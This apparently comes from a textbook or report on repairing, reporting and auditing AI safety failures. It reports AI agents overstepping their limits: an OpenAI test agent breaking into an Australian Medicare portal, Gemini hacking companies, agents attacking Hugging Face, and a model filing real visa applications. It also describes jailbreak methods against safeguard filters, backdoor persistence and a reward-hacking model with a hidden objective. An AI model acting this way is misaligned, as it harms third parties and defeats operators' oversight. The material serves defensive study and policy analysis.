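After confirming that an alert is real, the engineer on duty has to choose a repair. The fastest repairs often leave the cause in place, so she may need one measure to limit the harm immediately and another to replace it later. When a GPT-4o update proved sycophantic, OpenAI first edited the prompt and then rolled back the model.

| Repair | Speed | Reach | Side effects |
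|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the old snapshot | Minutes for one deployer; about a day for ChatGPT | Everyone who used the new version through that service | Brings back faults that the update had fixed |
| Change the system prompt | Minutes to hours | One product | Can distort unrelated answers; often fails against attackers |
| Retrain a filter | Hours to weeks | Every product behind the filter | Blocks harmless requests; may miss new variants |
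| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | Everyone who moves to the new version | Can weaken other refusals |
| Restrict access | Minutes to hours | Chosen users, tools or topics | Some legitimate users lose features |
| Withdraw the system | Minutes to hours | Every user of the service | Breaks the products that depend on it |

If the harm comes from an action the system takes, restricting its access to the tool involved is often the best first step. For example, the online shop could disconnect its refund tool while the assistant continued to answer questions.

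A new prompt gives much less protection against deliberate attacks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that attacks succeeded 74 per cent of the time against a model with no added defence and 75 per cent of the time against one with a prompt that primed it to refuse. A guard model, which screens requests separately, cut the rate to 3 per cent. A prompt can still correct mistakes that involve no attacker, such as a wrong refund period.

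### When rollback is impossible

Rollback requires an old version that is still available and works with the rest of the system. Developers retire old snapshots. Another host may still offer the same model, but moving there also changes the serving software and perhaps the filters. The old version may also have the same weakness, so the engineer should try the attack on it before switching.

Changed data can be a greater obstacle. If the assistant has spent a week saving false notes about customers, the old model will read those notes once the engineer restores it. She has to delete them or restore a copy of the memory from before the update, but she can't undo emails the assistant has sent.

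Copies on other companies' servers are also outside the deployer's control. A developer whose model runs on several cloud services has to deploy the repair to each one, which took Anthropic two weeks for its 2025 routing bug. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish corrected weights. Each host decides whether to adopt them, and anyone who has downloaded the old file can keep using it.

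### Repairs that create new faults

A repair changes a system's behaviour, so it is also an update and can cause regressions. For example, one of Anthropic's fixes in 2025 exposed an older bug.

Retraining can do similar damage. *Patcher* (2026) compared ways to remove a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, by changing the model's weights. After repair with either of two existing methods, the trigger for one type of backdoor still worked more than 95 per cent of the time. Several methods also made the model easier to jailbreak by ordinary means. The paper promotes its own method, so the comparison is not neutral, but the jailbreak finding fits the evidence that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

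### Filters trained on reported attacks

Retraining a filter leaves the model's weights unchanged and can be much faster. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a filter could learn from a single example of each of six jailbreak strategies. They had a language model write 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at other harmful goals, and trained the filter on these and on harmless queries. Averaged across three protected models, this cut the success rate of further attacks by 99.6 per cent for the same strategies and 93.6 per cent for altered versions. One altered version used requests in Morse code, after the filter had been trained on requests in a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes.

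A filter made of text patterns also cut the original attacks more than 15-fold after one example, but it did much worse on the altered versions. A patch that blocks the reported prompt may therefore match little more than that prompt's wording.

Two features of the experiment probably made the results better than they would be in practice. Peng and colleagues chose the altered attacks in advance, so no attacker was adapting to the new filter. They also took the harmless queries for training and testing from the same public collection, WildChat, which they acknowledge partly explains why the retrained filter refused so few harmless queries. The method also depends on the provider noticing the first successful attack.

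Later work confirmed that filters can fail badly on unfamiliar attacks but recover quickly when updated. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that leading filters stopped as few as 12 per cent of attacks of a kind they had not been trained on. Its filter, which detects unusual inputs and learns from them, reached a 100 per cent success rate after a median of two updates. After those updates, its F1 score, which penalises both missed attacks and false alarms, was 85 per cent on the kinds of prompt it had originally learned. Llama Guard, a widely used filter, scored 80 per cent after the same kind of retraining. An operator who retrains a filter on new attacks therefore has to check that it still handles the old ones.

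Some attacks reveal a fault in the filter's design that more training examples won't fix. Anthropic's earlier filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons judged the user's prompt and the model's answer separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around them. Attackers scattered a harmful question through ordinary-looking computer code and told the model to reassemble it, or had the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" so that its answer looked harmless on its own. Anthropic responded with a filter that reads the answer together with the prompt.

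Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old design and two in 226,000 queries to the new one, so the rate roughly halved. These counts are too small to establish whether the new design is less vulnerable. If the two designs were equally vulnerable and the queries independent, the new one would do at least this well about a quarter of the time.

The final version, which adds probes of the model's internal activity, gives better evidence that a redesign can reduce over-refusal. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05 per cent of requests, compared with 0.38 per cent for the original system. In a testing programme that totalled more than 1,700 hours, no tester found a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight target questions in full detail. But experts outside the programme had found universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field,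 for an intermediate version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Testing with close variants and harmless neighbours

A repair needs at least two tests, one to show that it stops the attack in other forms and one to show that it leaves similar harmless requests alone. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, provide a design for both. They start with a prompt that made a particular model give dangerous help, and a language model then writes 29 related prompts:

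- 19 harmful variants, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings
- five harmless prompts with the same structure as the original
- five harmless prompts that reuse its alarming words, for example in a request for general information

The repaired model gets two scores:

harmful-neighbour correction = share of the original and its 19 variants that the model refuses

benign-neighbour preservation = share of the ten harmless prompts that it does not refuse

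A model that refuses everything scores 100 per cent on refusing harmful requests and zero on answering harmless requests that resemble them. Canesse and colleagues tested four methods that change a model's internal signals while it runs. They found that a model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, could stay almost the same while the model began to refuse many of these harmless requests. Deployers who use a model through an API can't apply these repair methods, but they can test a filter or a prompt the same way.

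Suppose the shop trains a filter on attacks in which strangers pose as couriers to get an address. The engineer keeps some kinds of attack out of the training data, such as attacks in Spanish or by strangers posing as police officers. She also writes harmless questions about couriers and addresses.

| Test | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 100 held-out attacks | 40 succeed | 6 succeed |
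| 100 harmless questions about couriers and addresses | 1 blocked | 22 blocked |
| 1,000 ordinary customer messages | 10 blocked | 12 blocked |

The repair now blocks more than a fifth of customers who ask about couriers or addresses, and many of them may only want to know where their parcel is. The damage barely shows in the ordinary messages because only about 1 per cent of them concern these topics.

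She should hold out whole kinds of attack for the test, because a random split would put near-copies of the training examples in it. If she then adjusts the filter to improve its test results, she needs new cases for the next test, since she has fitted the filter to the old ones. She also has to rerun the full regression suite and have someone who knows about the new filter try to break it. A staged release can then show how many real customers the filter blocks by mistake.

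### NIST's argument for continuous repair

On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The agency concluded that organisations should replace a "one and done" model of security with continuous monitoring and updating. The argument, by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement.

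Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, first assumes an ideal system that accepts text of any length. A policy Π divides prompts into those it allows and those it blocks. The blocked set is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt with a harmless sentence. A checker C is a program that receives a statement T and a proposed proof *p*, and returns 1 only if T is true and *p* proves it. The main theorem says that for any checker there is a true statement T such that:

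C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p

The proof follows a method that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974:

1. Choose a large number *n*, and let T be the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. T is therefore true for infinitely many of the blocked prompts.
3. Write a program that searches through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first *x* for which the checker verifies T.
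4. This program needs only about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, plus a fixed number for its instructions, so for a large *n* it is shorter than *n* bits.
5. If it ever output an *x*, it would contradict T. The checker can therefore never verify T for any blocked prompt, even though T is true for infinitely many.

This does not establish the conclusion that NIST announced. The statement that the checker cannot verify is about how long a program must be to output *x*, not whether *x* is harmful or gets past a safeguard. Every *x* in the proof also comes from the set of prompts that the policy already blocks. A filter that blocks every prompt is a simple counterexample. The theorem holds for this filter, because it does not require the system to be useful, but nobody can evade the filter.

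Vassilev's second theorem covers real systems, which accept only a limited length of text. Its proof has an additional problem. In one of the proof's two cases, T is false, and the proof counts the checker's failure to verify T as confirming the theorem, even though a checker is supposed to reject false statements.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) comes closer to establishing a real limit on safeguards. It considers guardrails that decide which programs an AI agent may run. It proves that, for any kind of dangerous behaviour that some programs have and others lack, a guardrail that blocks every dangerous program must also block some harmless ones. A finite blacklist can't block every dangerous program, because there are infinitely many. The result applies to programs rather than conversations, and doesn't establish how many mistakes are unavoidable.

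Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating guardrails, and preparing to limit damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make finding new attacks take more resources than attackers have. Experience supports this advice better than the theorem does, since testers have repeatedly found ways around safeguards that had previously held.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

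Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for selected partners in cyber defence. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

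The withdrawal also affected customers of other companies. In *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, Vercel told users of its service, which passes requests to many models, that it did not know whether Fable 5 would return. They could still use Anthropic's other models.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic argued that this was routine defensive work. It said weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had deliberately set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it said the bypass allowed only requests within this safety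 margin.

Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that Anthropic sent some risky prompts to a less advanced model as a stopgap. It then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. When the filter blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it.

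Anthropic justified the return by saying that the original finding was minor, that the new filter blocked it, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong. The 99 per cent figure is limited evidence for the repair because it covers only the technique in Amazon's report, and Anthropic gave no success rate for variants. The company's first argument also weakens the case for the repair, because if other models could do the same work, blocking it in Fable 5 would have done little to hinder an attacker.

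The dispute was hard to resolve partly because the industry had no agreed way to rate jailbreaks. Anthropic has since proposed four criteria: how much capability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily it can be turned into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score low on the first. A shared scale could help a developer decide whether to add a new filter or withdraw the system entirely, though the developer benefits from a low score.

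Anthropic said the new filter also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. BridgeMind, a group that runs coding benchmarks, reported that Fable 5's debugging score fell from 86.2 before the suspension to 25.9 after it, and blamed frequent switches to Opus 4.8. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* notes that nobody has independently verified these results. Testing Opus 4.8 alone on the same tasks would help show whether the switches could explain so large a drop.

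## Reporting incidents and flaws

The repair of Claude Fable 5 began when Amazon researchers reported a way around its safeguards. Few laws require anyone to report such a flaw, since most reporting duties apply only to serious harm. Companies and researchers therefore decide for themselves whether to report much of what they find.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) divides incidents into *harm events*, which cause harm, and *near misses*, which could have caused harm but did not. Suppose an update makes the online shop's assistant more willing to reveal addresses. It is a harm event if a stranger gets an address, and a near miss if a filter deletes the address before the reply is sent. If an engineer notices the weakness while rerunning her tests, she has found a flaw. The legal consequences of these three cases can be very different, even though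 the cause is the same.

### The Medicare portal

One of the best-documented AI incidents is a break-in at an Australian government website. On 18 June 2026, or early on 19 June in Australia, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine for an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file.

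OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The non-public material included aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. The harm was therefore slight, but the people affected did not hear about the incident for months.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
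| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
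| 24 September | The Australian public learns of it | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary inquiry | 109 |

Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the inquiry that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. OpenAI had found the breach only by searching back through billions of test and training runs. An organisation that can't detect such an intrusion depends on the developer to look for it and report it.

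After recording the breach, OpenAI took another 29 days to send the email. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more first, but conceded that it should have shared partial information sooner. Some checking was reasonable, since a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time, but the vulnerability remained open on a public server throughout. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, has said that AI has cut the time between detecting a vulnerability and exploiting it from about two and a half years to about ten hours. Even if ten hours is much too low, a month was a long time to leave the agency uninformed.

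The government was also slow. OpenAI had written to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours. They rated the incident as low-impact, and the AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until four days after they had confirmed the vulnerability. An official at Services Australia also said he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything without mutual consent. A deadline that applied only to developers would not have prevented any of this.

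Other developers have also been slow. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by the co-founder of a security company, says that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days.

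### Legal definitions and deadlines

Two articles of the EU's AI Act require incident reports. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. General-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations are presumed to pose this risk. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how developers can comply with Article 55.

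California's SB 53 covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and some of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*. New York's RAISE Act is similar.

| Law | Reportable event | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days after learning of it; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority in the country of the incident | Set by each member state; for most high-risk duties, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Postponed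 in practice |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | The same harms; the Code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches | Without undue delay; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and 5 for a cybersecurity breach | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
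| SB 53 | Death or injury from tampering with a model's weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model's deception of its developer that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
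| RAISE Act | Essentially the same as SB 53 | 72 hours | An office within New York's Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The Digital Omnibus, an EU law that amended the AI Act in 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 applies only to systems that those rules classify as high-risk, so it probably has no practical effect before those dates.

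Once Article 73 applies, the reporting period will start when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. A deployer normally tells the provider first, but Freshfields, a law firm, notes that the deployer takes on the provider's reporting duties if the provider fails to answer within 24 hours. In sectors with their own equivalent reporting rules, such as critical infrastructure, Article 73 will require reports only of breaches of fundamental rights.

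The European Commission's official text of *Article 73* also allows a provider to send an incomplete report first and a complete one later. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have warned Services Australia while it continued to check the facts, which was its stated reason for waiting.

Under another clause, a provider must inform the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could hinder a later evaluation of the causes. Yet the same article requires corrective action without delay. An engineer who wants to retrain a filter at once can probably satisfy both requirements by first saving the old filter, the prompt and the logs, and sending the authorities a short initial report. The text has no explicit rule for emergency rollbacks. A provider that built its product on another company's model and accessed it through an alias may be unable to save the snapshot that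 caused the incident, because the developer may already have replaced it.

If a 15-day reporting deadline for the Medicare breach had run from 12 August, it would have fallen on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 15 August. However, SB 53 and the RAISE Act probably would not have covered the breach, since it killed or injured nobody and exposed little of value.

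OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. The AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta point out that OpenAI may not have had to report the attack, since it caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. California officials said the attack did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara of the Centre for the Governance of AI. A reporting law that doesn't cover an attack by hundreds of agents on another company will also miss most smaller failures.

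### When an update weakens a safeguard

Suppose a developer releases an update, reruns its safety tests a week later and finds that the attack success rate has risen from 2 to 9 per cent. It fixes the model and finds no sign that anyone exploited the weakness. This is not a serious incident under the EU definition, because the weakness has led to none of the listed harms. It is also not one of the three kinds of event in SB 53 that depend on harm.

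SB 53 covers one kind of event in which nobody has been harmed. Developers must report a model that deceives the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. They do not have to disclose a test result showing only that a model has become easier to jailbreak, because that involves no deception.

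An update that causes harm may still fall outside these laws. The shop's assistant gave three customers' addresses to strangers, but a customer-service chatbot is unlikely to count as high-risk under the EU's law, and three leaked addresses fall far short of a catastrophe under California's. In Europe, privacy law would probably apply instead. It gives a company 72 hours to report a leak of personal data to the regulator, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The report would describe the leaked data but might not mention that a model update caused the leak.

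GovAI recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The case for this is strong because the same weakness may cause no harm at one company and serious harm at another, and an early report could give the second company time to act. But a duty to report every near miss would produce far too many reports. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million conversations a day, reviewers confirmed 90 harmful ones daily, which would mean about 33,000 reports a year from one company. A workable rule would need a threshold, such as covering only near misses that could plausibly have killed someone or that gave an agent access to another organisation's computers.

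A broader duty could also discourage companies from looking for problems, since a company that never searches its logs has nothing to report. GovAI therefore proposes trials of legal protection for developers that report early and candidly. Aviation offers a precedent. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report dangerous mistakes to a confidential NASA system, and those who report within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. An AI version would need similar limits, or a careless developer could escape punishment for serious harm by reporting it promptly.

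On 22 August 2026, OpenAI also called on California to amend SB 53 so that developers would have to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. The wording quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* does not mention a duty to tell the affected organisation. The Medicare breach arguably involved the kind of conduct the proposal covers. OpenAI had known about the breach for at least ten days when it made the proposal, and did not tell the Australian government for another 19 days.

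### What governments have promised

On 10 November 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review of the Medicare breach. He told reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. However, the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government also plans a new regulator. It has not settled the reporting deadline or published the review's findings.

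No company has faced a penalty for the breach. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law. But the Australian Federal Police said it had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime, so it is unclear what an investigation would have concluded.

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the real State Department website after a practice copy of the form failed to load. No US federal law clearly requires companies to report such incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes what followed the disclosure. A White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and days later it put a defence official in charge of designing a reporting process.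 NIST and two security agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation.

The TechRadar article objects that these practices neglect the victims, who are mostly organisations that do not train or evaluate AI. It also reports that the practices treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, and therefore not as a loss of control. For example, if a hidden instruction in a product review made a shop's assistant pay out a refund, that would not count. The author's company sells security services, but the gap is real for deployers, because prompt injection is one of the main ways outsiders can make a working assistant act against its operator.

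California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging a public nuisance and a violation of the state's unfair competition law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI said the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. A lawsuit can compel a company to hand over evidence, but it comes months after the event and does little to warn other possible victims.

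### What happens to a report

In the EU, a national authority that receives a report under Article 73 will have seven days to take appropriate measures, and must notify the Commission immediately, even if it takes no action. The provider must investigate the incident, assess the risk and correct the fault. GovAI notes that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with one another.

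An incident report in California can be very short. The law, as CounselStack reproduces it, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. It does not require the model's version, so an official who reads two reports about the same product may be unable to tell whether they concern the same snapshot or different ones from before and after an update.

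The public can't obtain these reports through records requests. According to CalMatters (2025), the state will share them with legislators and the governor, possibly after removing what companies call trade secrets, and will publish a yearly summary starting in 2027. Some secrecy is sensible, since others could use a detailed report to repeat an attack. But deployers need to know whether their own versions have the reported weakness, and a yearly summary will probably be too late and too general to help them.

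Several developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have also agreed to share information privately about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says that details of how they use the agreement are unclear. The agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety, so a flaw that reveals customers' addresses would probably not qualify.

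### Reporting flaws before they cause harm

Software security has an older practice, *coordinated disclosure*, for weaknesses that nobody has yet exploited. The finder tells the vendor privately, gives it time to fix the fault (often 90 days), and then publishes the details. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that AI needs something similar, because outsiders who find flaws in AI systems often have no clear place to report them and may be punished for looking.

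They proposed a standard report form, programmes at each developer to receive the reports, and a shared centre to pass them on to everyone affected. The form has fields for the system's version and the time the flaw appeared, which matter a great deal for a system that changes every few weeks. Without these details, a developer who can't reproduce a jailbreak won't know whether an update fixed it or the finder got lucky once. A useful report should also include how many times the finder tried and how many attempts worked.

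Longpre and colleagues also want a *safe harbour* for researchers, a promise that a company will not sue them or close their accounts if they follow agreed rules. Many providers' terms forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, which testers have to make. American computer crime law is another worry. Fischer and Presta explain that prosecutors must prove that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is hard when an AI agent acted by itself. A researcher who deliberately probes a system can't rely on that defence. A safe harbour would probably encourage more reports, but a company would still have to distinguish researchers from attackers who claim to be researchers. Rules that limit how much data a tester may take or keep can help.

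Many companies already pay for reports of ordinary software faults through *bug bounties*, and some AI developers have extended these programmes to jailbreaks. In 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of its filters against chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI offered the same amount for one that made GPT-5 answer ten dangerous questions. A bounty gives skilled people a reason to report a flaw instead of selling it. But the company decides which flaws qualify, and OpenAI's programme required participants to sign a confidentiality agreement, so other developers might learn nothing from a successful attack. A bounty for universal jailbreaks also doesn't reward people for reporting that an update has made a chatbot flatter its users or mishandle refunds.

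Reporting is also harder when one flaw affects many models. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of odd-looking text that could break the safeguards of open-weight models, and some of the strings also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. They notified the companies before publishing. Someone who finds such a flaw today might have to contact a dozen developers and the hosts that serve their open-weight models, while thousands of deployers may have built products on those models. Telling only one developer leaves the others exposed once the attack becomes public, but telling everyone makes it more likely that someone will leak the flaw before the repairs are ready.

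When a software flaw affects several vendors, coordinating bodies contact all of them, and a public numbering system lets everyone refer to the same flaw. Jailbreaks are harder to fit into such a system because one that works on one version of a model often fails on the next, as with Mitra's attacks on Gemma. Somebody would therefore have to retest each attack after every release to keep the list of affected models accurate.

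### Public databases

Anyone can study past failures in public databases, but these contain only a small and uneven share of what goes wrong. CSET (2025), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that the few independent databases rely primarily on news and other public reports. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors group reports of the same event into one entry. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incidents monitor that uses software to find and classify news stories.

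Both methods favour failures that interest journalists. The Australian government announced the Medicare breach in late September, more than three months after it happened, and the breach had little chance of entering either database before then. The shop's leak of three addresses would probably never appear, and an entry for a safeguard that weakened without causing harm would have no news story to link to. A rise in the number of entries may therefore mean more failures, more use of AI or more press interest.

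The numbers also depend on what people count. The TechRadar article says four developers disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, but its own tally exceeds 80. OpenAI alone said in October that it had notified more than 100 organisations. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because one incident can affect several organisations and one account can cover several incidents. The databases also use different definitions. The AI Incident Database looks for events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm, while the OECD also records hazards, events that could plausibly lead to harm.

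These counts can't show which product is safer. Suppose a database lists 40 incidents for one chatbot and 10 for another. If the first has ten times as many users, it has less than half as many reported incidents per user.

The databases are also a poor guide to the effects of updates. To link a failure to an update, a researcher needs to know which version was running, but news stories usually name only the product, such as "ChatGPT" or "Grok". She can sometimes infer the version from the date of the failure and the provider's changelog, but not if the provider updated the model without announcing it or doesn't disclose which snapshot the chatbot uses.

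## Independent audits and the updates that require a new one

Incident databases record only failures that someone noticed and made public. Auditors can find weaknesses earlier because they examine a system whether or not anything has gone wrong. They are also independent of the company, so customers and regulators have more reason to believe them than the company's own testers. But an audit takes weeks or months, and the company may change the system as soon as it ends.

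### How an audit runs

Suppose the online shop hires an auditor to examine its customer-service assistant. They first agree on the scope, which should list the model snapshot, system prompt, filters, tools and memory she will examine, and the period the audit covers. If the scope includes only the model, her report won't cover the refund tool.

They then decide on the criteria, which can come from a law, a technical standard or the shop's own policy. That policy might require staff to run the regression suite before every prompt change. A company that writes its own criteria can make them easy to meet, so a clean report may only mean that the company met a low standard.

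Once the shop has given her access, she attacks the assistant herself and checks records to see whether staff followed the policy. Suppose they changed the prompt 60 times last year and skipped the regression suite six times. If she examines a random 20 of the changes, she has a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. If they skipped it only once, her chance is one in three. A sample large enough to reveal a careless habit can therefore easily miss a single lapse, even though one lapse could have caused the leak of addresses.

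The auditor's draft findings should give the evidence, the version affected and the criterion the shop failed to meet. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends letting a company correct factual errors at this stage without letting it influence the conclusions. The shop then agrees to fix each fault by a set date, and the auditor returns to check that the fixes work and haven't broken anything else.

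### What each kind of access reveals

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Documents describe how the company meant the system to behave, while an auditor's own queries produce evidence about the system itself. These queries are easy to repeat and work on any kind of model. However, they may reach a different version or filter from the one customers use, and some models can detect a test, so the paper overstates the case when it claims that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system behaves in practice.

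*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues for giving auditors two kinds of access beyond querying the model. The first is access to the model's weights. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, so she can find attacks that trial and error would miss. She can also study the model's internal signals, or train a copy further to see what it does. The second is access to material outside the model, such as training data, code, internal test results and details of how the company deploys the system, which helps her decide where to look.

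| Access | What an auditor can establish | What she may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | How the system answers her questions and attacks | Rare failures, hidden triggers and the cause of any fault |
| Internals | Whether stronger attacks succeed and how easily further training weakens refusals | Faults in the filters, tools and procedures around the model |
| Records and staff | Whether the company tested its updates, what it found and why it released them | Faults that nobody at the company looked for or wrote down |

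An experiment that Anthropic published in 2025 supports the argument for deeper access. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting known errors in the software that scored its answers. They asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. With so few teams, differences in skill might explain the result. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the experiment doesn't show which helped more.

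Access to weights is especially useful for judging how well a model will withstand updates. Bakman and colleagues proved that no black-box test can certify that a model will withstand them, but an auditor with a copy of the weights can train it on harmless examples and measure how many of its refusals remain, although the results cover only the kinds of training she tries.

Auditors can use records and interviews to find doubts that no test of the model would show. Expert testers who tried OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update before its release had such doubts, and an auditor who spoke to them could have asked why the company had no test for sycophancy.

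Brundage and colleagues found that in December 2025 most outside evaluators had only black-box access, usually under confidential contracts. Companies often updated a system after an evaluation without letting evaluators examine it again.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover whole companies, because an accurate audit of one system can still give a misleading picture of the risk. A developer's main chatbot may be well controlled while a version for one large customer has weaker filters. A company may also protect its public API but store its model weights so insecurely that a thief could steal them and run the model without safeguards.

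To show how much an audit has ruled out, the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are its own loose estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit can detect | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
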